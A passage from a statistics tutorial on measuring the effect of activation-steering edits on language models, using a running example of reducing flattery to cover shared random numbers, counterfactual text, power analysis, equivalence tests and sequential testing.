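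The fork rate also limits the size of an effect, because only forked pairs can have different scores. If 3% of pairs fork, the edit can't change the flattery rate by more than three percentage points. In practice, this limit is usually too loose to help. Across eight pairs of decoding rules, the observed accuracy difference never exceeded 2.4% of the limit. Min-p and top-p had a fork probability of 71% at 256 tokens, but their accuracy differed by only 1.7 points. To guarantee a difference below 10 points over 1,024 tokens, two rules could disagree on only about one token in 10,000. A high fork rate is therefore poor evidence that an edit changed the behavior of interest.

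These gains may not carry over to steering vectors. An edit changes the probabilities and can reorder the tokens, so the simple coupling above no longer applies. The experiments also used short answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. The flattery team therefore still has to measure $\rho$ in its own pilot.

### Keeping the random numbers in step

A pseudo-random number generator produces one long sequence, and each draw takes the next number. Suppose the flattery team seeds the generator once in each arm and then runs its 200 prompts in order. On the first prompt, the unedited reply ends after 80 tokens and the edited reply after 95. If each token uses one number, the second prompt starts with number 81 in the unedited arm and number 96 in the edited arm. From then on, the arms use different numbers at every position and behave as if independent. The estimated effect remains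 unbiased and the software reports no error, but the gain in precision is lost. Misalignment like this may explain why the plain shared seed did so badly in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment.

The solution is to compute each random number from a key that identifies where the number is used. For the flattery team, the key would contain the prompt, the repeat and the token position, and with Gumbel noise also the token in the vocabulary. A hash function turns the key into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key. The key must not include the arm, so that both arms get the same number. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends the same method for experiments that trace an AI agent's decision back to individual steps, using a key that contains the run, the step and the repeat, and never the preceding text.

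Some widely used software already does this or something close to it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that computes Gumbel noise with a seeded hash function. This sampler replaced a standard PyTorch function whose results could depend on how the server grouped requests. vLLM gives each seeded request its own generator, so a long reply to one prompt doesn't change the random numbers used for the next.

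The team can test its setup by running the unedited model in both arms, which should make every pair of texts identical. Khanbayov and Kurban did this and found no forks in 200 pairs. But this test can miss the error described above, because identical models produce replies of identical length, so both arms keep using the same random numbers even with a single generator. Running the prompts in a different order in each arm would expose the error, because the pairs would then still match with keyed numbers but not with a single generator.

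### Agreement can collapse with a large vocabulary

Mahale gives an exact formula for how often two arms agree when they share random numbers through inverse-transform sampling, which picks a point on a line of probabilities. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the total probability of all tokens up to and including token $i$ in the two arms. Then

$$P(\text{same token}) = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\big).$$

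Each term is the overlap between a token's stretch of the line in one arm and its stretch in the other. In the previous section's three-token example, the order A, C, B gives overlaps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to the 0.80 agreement found there.

Mahale tested the formula on artificial distributions over 32 tokens, with a total variation distance of 0.179 between the arms. The two arms drew the same token 82.1% of the time under maximal coupling and 41.2% under shared inverse-transform sampling. Further calculations used nearly the same distance and vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. Agreement stayed at 82% under maximal coupling but ranged from 63.1% down to 0.44% under inverse-transform sampling. Daliri and colleagues proved a guarantee under which shared Gumbel noise would give at least 69% agreement at these distances, whatever the vocabulary size.

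These figures are a good reason to avoid inverse-transform sampling when a method that doesn't depend on token order is available. They don't predict what would happen in a language model, because Mahale didn't test one and the results for inverse-transform sampling changed considerably with how the two distributions differed.

Sorting the tokens by probability before placing them on the line makes the result even harder to predict. In one case it reduced agreement from 41.2% to 8.6%. In another, where a few tokens dominated both arms, it raised agreement from 63.1% to 77.4%. After finding the second case, Mahale withdrew an earlier claim that sorting was always harmful. The remaining objection is that an edit can change the sorted order, so the two arms no longer use the same line. Researchers who use inverse-transform sampling should fix one order in advance for both arms.

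### One seed for every prompt

The opposite mistake is to share too much by using one seed for every prompt. As the previous section described, this can correlate the scores of different prompts. Even a correlation of 0.01 among the team's 200 paired differences would multiply the variance of their average by 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. With one sample per prompt and $\rho$ = 0.4, the standard error would rise from 0.030 to 0.052.

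The team couldn't detect this from its results, because all 200 prompts would belong to one group. Ten repeats, each with one seed for all prompts, would still give only ten groups. Putting both the prompt and the repeat in the key avoids the problem.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* tested whether a model's answers to different questions vary together. In 12 runs where every answer had its own seed, the test detected no such pattern. In the run with one seed for all questions, the strongest pattern measured 10.0, compared with an expected limit of 2.7 for independent answers. The letter of the correct answer explained 73% of the variation in how strongly each question followed that pattern.

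Other shared inputs can have the same effect. In two more runs, each pass through the test placed the same five randomly chosen example questions before every question, which also made the answers correlated. If the flattery team varies its system prompt between passes, it should likewise treat the 200 replies in each pass as a group rather than as independent.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

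Sharing random numbers works best if the model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. As noted in the first section, other users' requests can change the rounding on a shared server. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a program might compute (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0 but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, and other users' traffic determines how large a batch is. A common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same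 result each time.

The resulting differences can show up in the text. Mahale cites the lab's measurement, in which 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero contained 80 different texts. The replies first differed at the 103rd token. When the lab used calculations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

LMSYS added such calculations to SGLang, a program for running language models. In 50 trials with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the normal settings produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the new settings always produced the same output for a given prompt. The new settings also work when the temperature is above zero. They slowed the model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the lab's own version, and LMSYS recommended them mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

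Researchers who run a model themselves can instead process one request at a time, as Khanbayov and Kurban did. They had found that raising the batch size from 1 to 8 or 64 changed some next-token scores by up to 0.94. At a temperature of 1, a change that large can multiply a token's odds by about 2.6.

Rounding that affects both arms in the same way does little harm to an estimate of the average effect, though it causes some extra forks, which reduce precision. A systematic difference between the arms is more serious. For example, a team might run its steering vector in slow research code, one prompt at a time, and take its unedited replies from a fast server that uses large batches. The measured effect would then include the difference between the two systems. Both arms should use the same software, hardware and batch size.

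Claims about individual texts are more vulnerable. If 8% of unedited pairs fork even though they share all their random numbers, a fork in one edited pair might have nothing to do with the edit. Researchers should measure how often unedited pairs fork before they interpret any single pair. Mahale goes further and says researchers shouldn't report any effect smaller than the variation between repeated unedited runs.

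### Would this particular text have been different?

Suppose the unedited model flattered a user about a poem, and the edited model, with the same random numbers, criticized the poem frankly. The team may want to conclude that the edit would have prevented this instance of flattery. Ravfogel and colleagues call the second text a counterfactual string. As the first section noted, its wording depends on an assumption about how the random numbers produce the text.

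The three-token example makes this dependence visible. Tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the edit and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with it. Suppose each reply is a single token and only C is flattering. The flattery rate is 0.2 in both arms, so the average effect is zero. Now take a case where the unedited model chose C. The chance that the edited model would have avoided flattery depends on the coupling:

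| How the two arms share random numbers | Chance that the edited reply would not have flattered |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 80% |
| Inverse transform, order A, C, B | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 9% |
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0% |
| Maximal coupling | 0% |

With the order A, C, B, the unedited model chooses C when the random number is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the edited model chooses it between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges overlap on half of the unedited model's range, which gives the 50%. With the order A, B, C, both models choose C between 0.8 and 1, so the edit never changes a flattering reply. Under Gumbel-max, both models choose C with probability 0.182, which is 91% of the unedited model's 0.2 probability of choosing C.

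Each model's own probabilities are the same in every row, so no amount of sampled text could show which row is correct. A matched pair shows one possible version of what would have happened to a text, but doesn't prove that version is correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max account on the grounds that it avoids the arbitrary dependence on token order and has the counterfactual stability described in the previous section. The account also follows from a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, if the noise added to each option's fixed score is independent and has the same distribution for every option. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise then reproduces the softmax probabilities. But Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone's model as an appeal to precedent, and they note that other mechanisms are also counterfactually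 stable.

If the software used Gumbel-max sampling and the team recorded the seed, they can rerun it with the edit and the same seed to find out what that software would have produced. Another sampler that follows the model's probabilities just as exactly could have produced a different text, so the result depends partly on the sampler.

Fresh random numbers are no better for questions about single runs. Mahale shows this with a four-step process in which the first and third steps do nothing. The second step retrieves a value of 0 or 1 at random, and the fourth copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. In a run where the outcome was 1, redrawing the first step and everything after it lowered the expected outcome by 0.5. Redrawing from the second step, which does affect the outcome, lowered it by the same amount. When the later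 steps kept their original random numbers, the first step correctly had an effect of zero.

But a zero difference under shared noise doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the noise makes the fourth step reverse the retrieved value, so the two values are always opposite and the outcome is always 0.5. Changing the second step then affects both values but not the outcome. Similarly, if a matched pair of replies gets the same score, the edit may still change the score on that prompt under other draws.

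### Working backwards from an existing text

Researchers often have a text without a record of the random numbers behind it. Ravfogel and colleagues found a way to draw noise values that are consistent with it. For each token in the text, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Draw a value for the winning total, which is the chosen token's log-probability plus its noise. This total follows a standard Gumbel distribution.
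3. For every other token, draw a total from that token's own Gumbel distribution, allowing only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total. What remains is its noise.

Adding this noise to the edited model's log-probabilities and choosing the token with the highest total at each step gives a counterfactual text. If that text is longer than the original, the extra tokens use fresh noise.

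Suppose the unedited model chose A in the three-token example. One possible set of totals is 0.40 for A, −0.20 for B and −1.50 for C, which gives noise of 1.09, 1.00 and 0.11. The edited totals are then 0.18, 0.09 and −1.50, so the edited model also chooses A. But B's original total could also have been 0.30, which would make its noise 1.50 and its edited total 0.59, and the edited model would choose B. Across all the noise values that fit the original choice, the edited model chooses A 80% of the time, B 16% and C 4%. Even with a fixed coupling, one text therefore has many possible counterfactuals, and researchers should draw several.

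Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, had an unedited model write up to 25 more tokens, and generated a counterfactual for each continuation. Most of these sentences were unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should not have changed them. They measured the edit distance between each continuation and its counterfactual, which is the share of the text that would have to change to turn one into the other.

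The two knowledge edits, which changed the location of the Louvre to Rome and of koalas to New Zealand, were the most precise, with distances of about 10–15%. In the random examples that Ravfogel and colleagues print, these edits left eight of ten continuations unchanged. In one of the other two, the koala edit changed the stated location of an unrelated species from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering the models' representation of gender changed all ten continuations. With 99% agreement per token, about 78% of texts would still be identical after 25 tokens. Ten examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that strong steering can cause forks much sooner than in the calculation at the start of this section.

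Of 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit, while the other 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed details it should have left alone. In the counterfactual version of one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108.

Edit distance is a rough measure of side effects. If the two versions differ at an early token, almost everything after it may differ too, even if both are equally sensible. A different coupling would also give different distances for the same internal edit. To test whether an internal edit makes unrelated text worse or less accurate, researchers would need to score those qualities and estimate an average effect.

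### Shared noise changes win rates

Sharing random numbers leaves average scores alone but can change win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's reply to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show this with three models and two prompts, each with one preferred answer and one worse answer:

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared noise |
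|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent draws, but model 1 ranks first and model 2 last with shared noise. These are exact long-run rates, so more samples wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

If two models give the preferred answer to a single prompt with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first wins with probability $p(1-q)$ under independent draws. Under shared noise, the model with the higher probability never loses, for the reason given in the previous section, and wins with probability $|p-q|$.

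A win rate ignores losses, and independent draws let each model win many comparisons by luck. Subtracting losses from wins gives $p - q$ with either method, so the two methods agree, and model 1 comes first because it has the highest average.

With only two arms, such as an edited and an unedited model, the same arm therefore comes out ahead with or without shared noise. Take the previous section's prompt with two possible answers, where the flattery rate is 0.30 without the edit and 0.24 with it. Under independent draws, the unedited reply alone flatters in 22.8% of pairs, and the edited reply alone in 16.8%. With shared Gumbel noise, the figures are 6% and 0%. The difference is six points in both cases. But if the team reported only the pairs with different scores, the edited reply would be the less flattering one in 58% of them under independent draws and in 100% under shared noise. A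 reader could mistake the 100% for a much stronger effect.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested replies to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. Win rates were generally lower with shared noise, partly because similar models tied more often. Ties between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy rose by 24%. These two models shared first place with independent draws, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383, but the original ranked first alone with shared noise, with 0.367 against 0.356.

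The result for two arms holds only if there are just two possible scores. Suppose both arms receive grades of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A coupling could pair every 1 in the unedited arm with a 2 in the edited arm, every 2 with a 3, and every 3 with a 1. The edited arm would then win two thirds of the comparisons, even though both arms have the same distribution of grades. With independent draws, each arm would win one third. The difference in average grade is zero either way, so the flattery team should use that difference as its main result. If the team also reports a win rate, it should say how it generated the replies.

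## How many prompts and samples are enough?

The flattery team has used 200 prompts without checking whether that is enough. With one independent sample per prompt in each arm, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. The edit's true effect is 6 points. The team could have calculated before generating any text that a test at the usual 5% level would miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

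### The smallest effect a design can detect

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short of that threshold, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

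$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE}.$$

The squared standard error is $V/N$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $V$ is the variance before dividing by $N$, which an earlier section calculated for each design. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

Miller gives equivalent formulas for comparing two models. For the flattery experiment, with a correlation of 0.4 between arms that share random numbers, they give:

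| Design | Smallest detectable effect with 200 prompts per arm | Prompts needed to detect 6 points | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each arm, $K=1$ | 12.4 points | 855 per arm | 1,710 |
| Same prompts, $K=1$ | 10.7 points | 637 | 1,274 |
| Same prompts, shared random numbers, $K=1$ | 8.4 points | 392 | 784 |
| Same prompts, $K=10$ | 3.9 points | 84 | 1,680 |
| Same prompts, shared random numbers, $K=10$ | 3.3 points | 59 | 1,180 |
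| Same prompts, unlimited $K$ | 2.0 points | 22 | unlimited |

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a 3-point drop takes four times as many prompts as detecting a 6-point drop.

The table assumes perfect scoring. The judge model from the second section, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, shrinks the measured drop from 6 points to 4.5 and adds noise. With the same prompts in both arms and $K=1$, the team would need about 1,414 prompts instead of 637. A better judge could save more money than a longer list of prompts would cost.

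Rare behaviors need far larger samples, because even a large relative change in a low rate is a small absolute change. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a fall in the rate of unsafe replies from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per arm, which matches the result of the formula above.

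### More prompts or more samples?

With one sample per prompt, 637 prompts require 1,274 replies. With ten samples per prompt, 84 prompts are enough, but they require 1,680 replies. If good prompts are easy to get, one sample on each of many prompts is the most efficient design, because every new reply also adds information about a new prompt. Extra samples make sense when prompts are scarce or hard to write and check.

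Suppose a new prompt costs $r$ times as much as generating and scoring one pair of replies. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from

$$K = \sqrt{r \times \frac{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_E^2}{\omega^2}},$$

where the numerator is the sampling variance of the two arms (0.282 in the example) and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the edit's effect between prompts (0.01). If a prompt costs as much as one pair of replies, the best $K$ is about 5. If it costs as much as ten pairs, the best $K$ is about 17.

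Taking more samples can't reduce the requirement below 22 prompts. But with so few prompts, the test should use Student's t distribution, which raises the requirement to about 24. Such a small set could also miss whole categories of prompt on which the edit behaves differently.

This minimum depends on $\omega^2$. Miller's worked example uses a value of 1/9, eleven times the value in the flattery example. At that value, even with no sampling noise, detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions and detecting a 6-point difference would take 243. Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. The difference between two versions of one model will usually vary less from question to question than the difference between two separate models, but a steering vector with erratic effects could raise $\omega^2$ well above 0.01.

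### How large studies have been

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to language processing research, which had largely ignored it. For three widely used tests, they found that the average improvement claimed in papers was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. One of these tests, MRPC, has 1,725 items, enough to reliably detect gains of 1.62 percentage points or more, but the average claimed gain was 0.63 points.

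Studies with human raters had even less statistical power. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations with typical amounts of variation, the most common design, 100 items with three raters each, had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

No similar survey of steering or interpretability papers seems to exist. The nearest figure comes from a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics (cited in Arawjo, 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*).

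Individual steering studies vary widely in size. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) sampled six steered and six unsteered replies to each of 20 prompts, and repeated this 16 times for each model variant. The study tested what another language model could work out from the replies, so it didn't need to estimate an average effect. If the flattery experiment used this design, one round could detect a drop of about 15 points. Combining all 16 rounds would only reduce the smallest detectable drop to about 7 points, because the 20 prompts would stay the same.

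*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) generated 2,400 outputs, but only 100 for each combination of four conditions and six strengths. One of its comparisons had a 95% interval extending about 4.6 points either way, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 6.6 points. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 128,000 replies per model to measure how steering one behavior changes others. Even with that many replies, the patterns of effects estimated from two separate halves of the prompts had correlations of only 0.73 to 0.86.

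### Planning from a pilot

The flattery team can estimate the variances from a small pilot, say 50 prompts with five samples per prompt in each arm. For each prompt and arm, it takes the share $\hat p$ of flattering replies and computes

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

For a prompt with two flattering replies out of five, the estimated variance is 5/4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. Averaging these estimates over the prompts in an arm gives that arm's sampling variance. Subtracting the sampling noise from the variance of the paired differences, as described earlier, then gives $\omega^2$.

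A pilot of this size measures the sampling variance fairly well but $\omega^2$ badly. The variance of the paired differences would be about 0.066. Its standard error, about 0.013, is larger than the true $\omega^2$ of 0.01, so the estimate of $\omega^2$ could easily be 0.03 or negative. The team should check how much its plan depends on $\omega^2$. If $\omega^2$ were 0.03, the design with $K=1$ would need 681 prompts instead of 637, but the design with $K=10$ would need 127 instead of 84. Designs with many samples per prompt are therefore riskier when nobody knows how much the edit's effect varies.

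For small sets of prompts, rare behaviors or unusual tests, the formula may be inaccurate. Card and colleagues recommend simulation instead. For the flattery experiment, the procedure would be:

1. Invent a set of prompts, giving each one a flattery rate without the edit and another with it. Choose the rates to match the assumed average effect and the pilot's variances.
2. Draw $K$ random scores for each prompt in each arm.
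3. Run the planned test on these scores.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.

The team shouldn't take the effect size from the pilot. If the true drop is 6 points, the pilot's estimate, with a standard error of 3.6 points, would show a drop of 10 points or more about one time in seven. Planning for a 10-point drop gives 230 prompts at $K=1$, which would provide only 39% power to detect the true drop. Teams are also most likely to continue after pilots that overestimate the effect in this way. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, note a related problem in replication studies, where choosing a sample size to detect the original estimate gives less power, on average, than the researchers intended.

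It is better to start with the smallest effect that would matter. If nobody would use the steering vector for a reduction of less than five points, the team should plan to detect a five-point reduction, which takes 917 prompts at $K=1$. If it can't run that many, it can share random numbers or draw more samples per prompt, or decide the experiment isn't worth running.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

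With 200 prompts and $K=1$, the flattery experiment has 35% power. An estimate must reach 7.5 points to be significant, so every significant drop overstates the true effect of 6 points. The average significant estimate is about 10 points. The table shows what happens with smaller true effects and the same standard error of 3.8 points:

| True drop | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
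|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 35% | 10.1 points | 1.7 times | less than 0.1% |
| 3 points | 12% | 9.4 points | 3.1 times | 2.5% |
| 1 point | 6% | 9.0 points | 9.0 times | 23% |

The average significant estimate only varies from 9.0 to 10.1 points, although the true drop varies from 1 to 6, so a reader who sees only a significant result from this design learns little about the size of the effect. Significant estimates almost never have the wrong sign at 35% power, but they often do when the true effect is tiny compared with the noise. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes a similar simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. In a study with 6% power, significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

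If researchers publish only significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) cites large replication projects in psychology, social science and cancer biology that found effects well below the original ones. Vu and Faridani estimate that in experimental economics, psychology and social science, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance of being significant again, in the same direction, in a repeat of the same size. Even with a p-value of 0.01, the chance is only 40% in experimental economics. They attribute these low rates to low power in the original studies. Steering experiments may do better or worse, since their typical effects and sample sizes differ. Choosing the best of many steering strengths exaggerates effects in a similar way, as a later section explains.

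Researchers sometimes try to show that a finished study was large enough by computing its power from the effect they observed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports power above 0.99 on this basis for a difference of 12.8 percentage points. This "post hoc" power is only the p-value in another form. As Tanboga notes, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of 50%, whatever the sample size. The same study also gives a more useful calculation, of the smallest effect that 200 replies per group could detect. From a flattery rate of 30%, that would be a drop of about 12 points.

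### What a non-significant result means

At 35% power, a real 6-point drop gives a non-significant result 65% of the time. Reporting each non-significant result as "the edit had no effect" would therefore be wrong in most repeats of the experiment. Tanboga notes that the abstracts of more than half of clinical trials with non-significant results contain this kind of claim.

The confidence interval is more informative. Suppose the team decides in advance that changes smaller than three points don't matter. All of the following results are non-significant:

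- An estimate of −0.060 with a 95% interval from −0.135 to 0.015 is inconclusive. The edit might reduce flattery considerably or do nothing.
- An estimate of 0.015 with an interval from −0.005 to 0.035 rules out a useful reduction, but the edit might increase flattery.
- An estimate of −0.005 with an interval from −0.025 to 0.015 rules out any change that matters in either direction.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) steered models along a direction associated with incorrect answers, using 60 replies per condition. If the conditions are treated as independent, the experiment had 80% power to detect only differences of about 26 points or more. In six of seven runs, the rate of incorrect answers differed by five points or less between the strongest steering in each direction. The seventh showed a 25-point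 difference, but most of the steered replies that Zolfaghari inspected from that model were meaningless repetition. Zolfaghari rightly concluded that the experiment gave no reliable evidence for or against the direction having a causal role.

A null result is more convincing if the same method has detected a known effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether a steering vector against sycophancy had a more specific effect than other directions, and one model failed their combined test. They then applied the same kind of test to vectors for continuing English text in French. These passed in two models, which showed that the test can be passed. But they hadn't measured the power of one component of the original test, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for a specific effect, not as evidence that there was none.

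### Testing for equivalence

To show that an edit has no meaningful effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest change they would consider negligible, and they must choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise they could pick whatever margin the data happen to satisfy. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the data rule out a drop as large as the margin.
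2. Test whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the flattery team chooses a margin of three points for an edit that really leaves the flattery rate unchanged on every prompt. For 80% power, it needs

$$N = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,V}{0.03^2} = \frac{8.56\,V}{0.0009}.$$

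The second multiplier is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because an estimate that is too high or too low by chance can make the test fail. With $K=1$, $V$ is 2 × 0.150 = 0.30, and the team needs 2,855 prompts. With $K=10$, it needs 286. Either way, ruling out a 3-point effect takes several thousand replies.

If the team used 286 prompts with $K=10$ and observed a change of −0.005, the 90% interval would run from −0.022 to 0.012, and the team could claim equivalence. With 200 prompts and $K=1$, the same estimate would have an interval from −0.069 to 0.059. The result would be non-significant in both cases, but only the larger experiment would show that the effect is negligible.

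A result can also be both significant and equivalent. In a very large experiment, a one-point drop could be clearly different from zero and still lie well inside the equivalence margin.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same test to check claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, with a registered margin of two percentage points. The number of items needed depends on how often the original and compressed models disagree. One claim rested on a benchmark of 1,838 items. By the formula above, that is enough only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 9% of the items.

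If only harm matters, such as when a team wants to show that an edit doesn't make answers less accurate, one of the two one-sided tests is enough. This is called a non-inferiority test. Xu and Chen fixed such margins in advance in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which compared simple and elaborate ways of running small models. In seven of nine test comparisons, turning off step-by-step reasoning was not meaningfully worse than calling the model again when its first answer had nearly run out of tokens.

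### Noise floors in "Lagged Coupling"

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) shows why it matters whether a null result comes with a margin. Xun studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. In every case, a simple classifier could read a target variable from the model's internal activations almost perfectly. Xun then steered the model along the direction the classifier used and measured how much the correct answer's raw score changed relative to that of its strongest rival.

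In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random edits of the same size. Xun calls these results "null-equivalent", but they are ordinary non-significant results, because the criterion doesn't set how small an effect must be to count as negligible. More noise makes a non-significant result more likely but an equivalence test harder to pass.

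Xun reports a noise floor for each model, defined as the median size of the random edits' effects. It rose from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest steering effect in any model was 0.016, which is below the floor for the two largest models but above it for the other four.

Suppose Xun had chosen a margin of 0.04 in advance. When a model is split evenly between two answers, a change of 0.04 in their relative score shifts the probability by one percentage point. If the random edits' effects follow a bell curve around zero, the noise floors imply these 90% intervals:

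| Model size | Noise floor | 90% interval extends | Could it fit within ±0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.0040 | ±0.010 | Yes |
| 410 million | 0.0060 | ±0.015 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 0.0062 | ±0.015 | Yes |
| 2.8 billion | 0.0118 | ±0.029 | Only for effects below about 0.011 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0286 | ±0.070 | No |
| 12 billion | 0.0328 | ±0.080 | No |

Even the largest observed effect would pass in the three smallest models, but in the two largest, an observed effect of exactly zero would fail. This rough calculation ignores any precision gained by combining Xun's four types of task, but it suggests that the evidence for a negligible effect is good in small models and weak in large ones, although Xun gives both the same label. Xun does publish the noise floors and says that every null result is relative to them. The experiment measured raw scores, not sampled text, so it doesn't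 directly show how often the models' written answers would change.

### Checking results before the experiment is finished

All the calculations so far assume that the team fixes the number of prompts in advance and tests once. Testing after every batch and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another chance to get one. If the edit does nothing and the team tests at five equally spaced points, say after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 prompts, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%. If the team kept adding prompts and testing forever, it would eventually get a significant result even though the edit did nothing.

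Clinical trials often use group sequential tests, which allow a planned number of looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, the estimate must be at least 2.41 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it at each look, using 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

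Testing at several looks requires a larger maximum sample. To keep 80% power for the 6-point effect at $K=1$, the team would need to plan for about 783 prompts with Pocock's thresholds or 655 with O'Brien–Fleming, compared with 637 for a single test. If the effect is larger than expected, the experiment will probably stop early and avoid running many of those prompts. O'Brien–Fleming suits a team that expects to need nearly all its prompts, while Pocock's method gives a better chance of stopping at the first or second look.

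Other sequential tests allow a look after every prompt, with no fixed end. One of them works like a series of bets on the prompts where the two replies get different scores. If the edit does nothing, flattery is as likely to appear as to disappear on each of these prompts, so no betting strategy can expect to make money:

1. Start with two imaginary accounts of 50 cents each.
2. At each disagreement, bet 20% of the first account that flattery disappeared and 20% of the second that it appeared. A win multiplies an account by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8.
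3. Stop and report an effect if the two accounts together ever reach $20.

In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying your starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the false-positive rate is at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. In the earlier McNemar example, flattery disappeared on 36 prompts and appeared on 24. The accounts would hold about $1.69 in total, so the team would continue. With a real 6-point drop, this test would need about 600 prompts on average, though some runs would need far more.

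Sequential tests control false positives, but stopping early can still exaggerate the estimated effect. Under Pocock's thresholds, the team could stop after 40 prompts only if it observed a change of at least 21 points, more than three times the true effect. A team that stops early should report the stopping rule with its estimate, and run new prompts if it needs to know the size of the effect.

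## Which control conditions show that this particular edit caused the change?

A comparison with the unedited arm can show that the edited model flatters less, but the drop could have several causes. The software that applies the edit might have changed the text, any edit of the same size might have had the same effect, or the edit might have garbled some replies. To rule these out, researchers add control conditions that match the edited arm as closely as possible except in the feature that is supposed to matter.

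### Unedited against unedited

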